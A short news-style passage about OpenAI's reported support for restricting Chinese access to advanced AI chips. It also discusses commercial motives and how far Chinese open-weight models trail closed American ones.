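OpenAI reportedly backed a bipartisan effort in Congress to restrict Chinese access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". But he thought commercial considerations were a major factor, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't have "huge moats" against cheaper rivals. Many of the strongest open-weight models, which customers can run on their own computers, come from Chinese companies.

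Self-interest may not be the only reason for the chip restrictions. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated in September that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If American companies stopped at a limit that Chinese developers had not agreed to, a Chinese model could reach that limit about four months later and then pass it. Restricting chips might lengthen the gap, but it would also make Beijing less willing to join, and a limit without China would hold only while Chinese developers remained behind.
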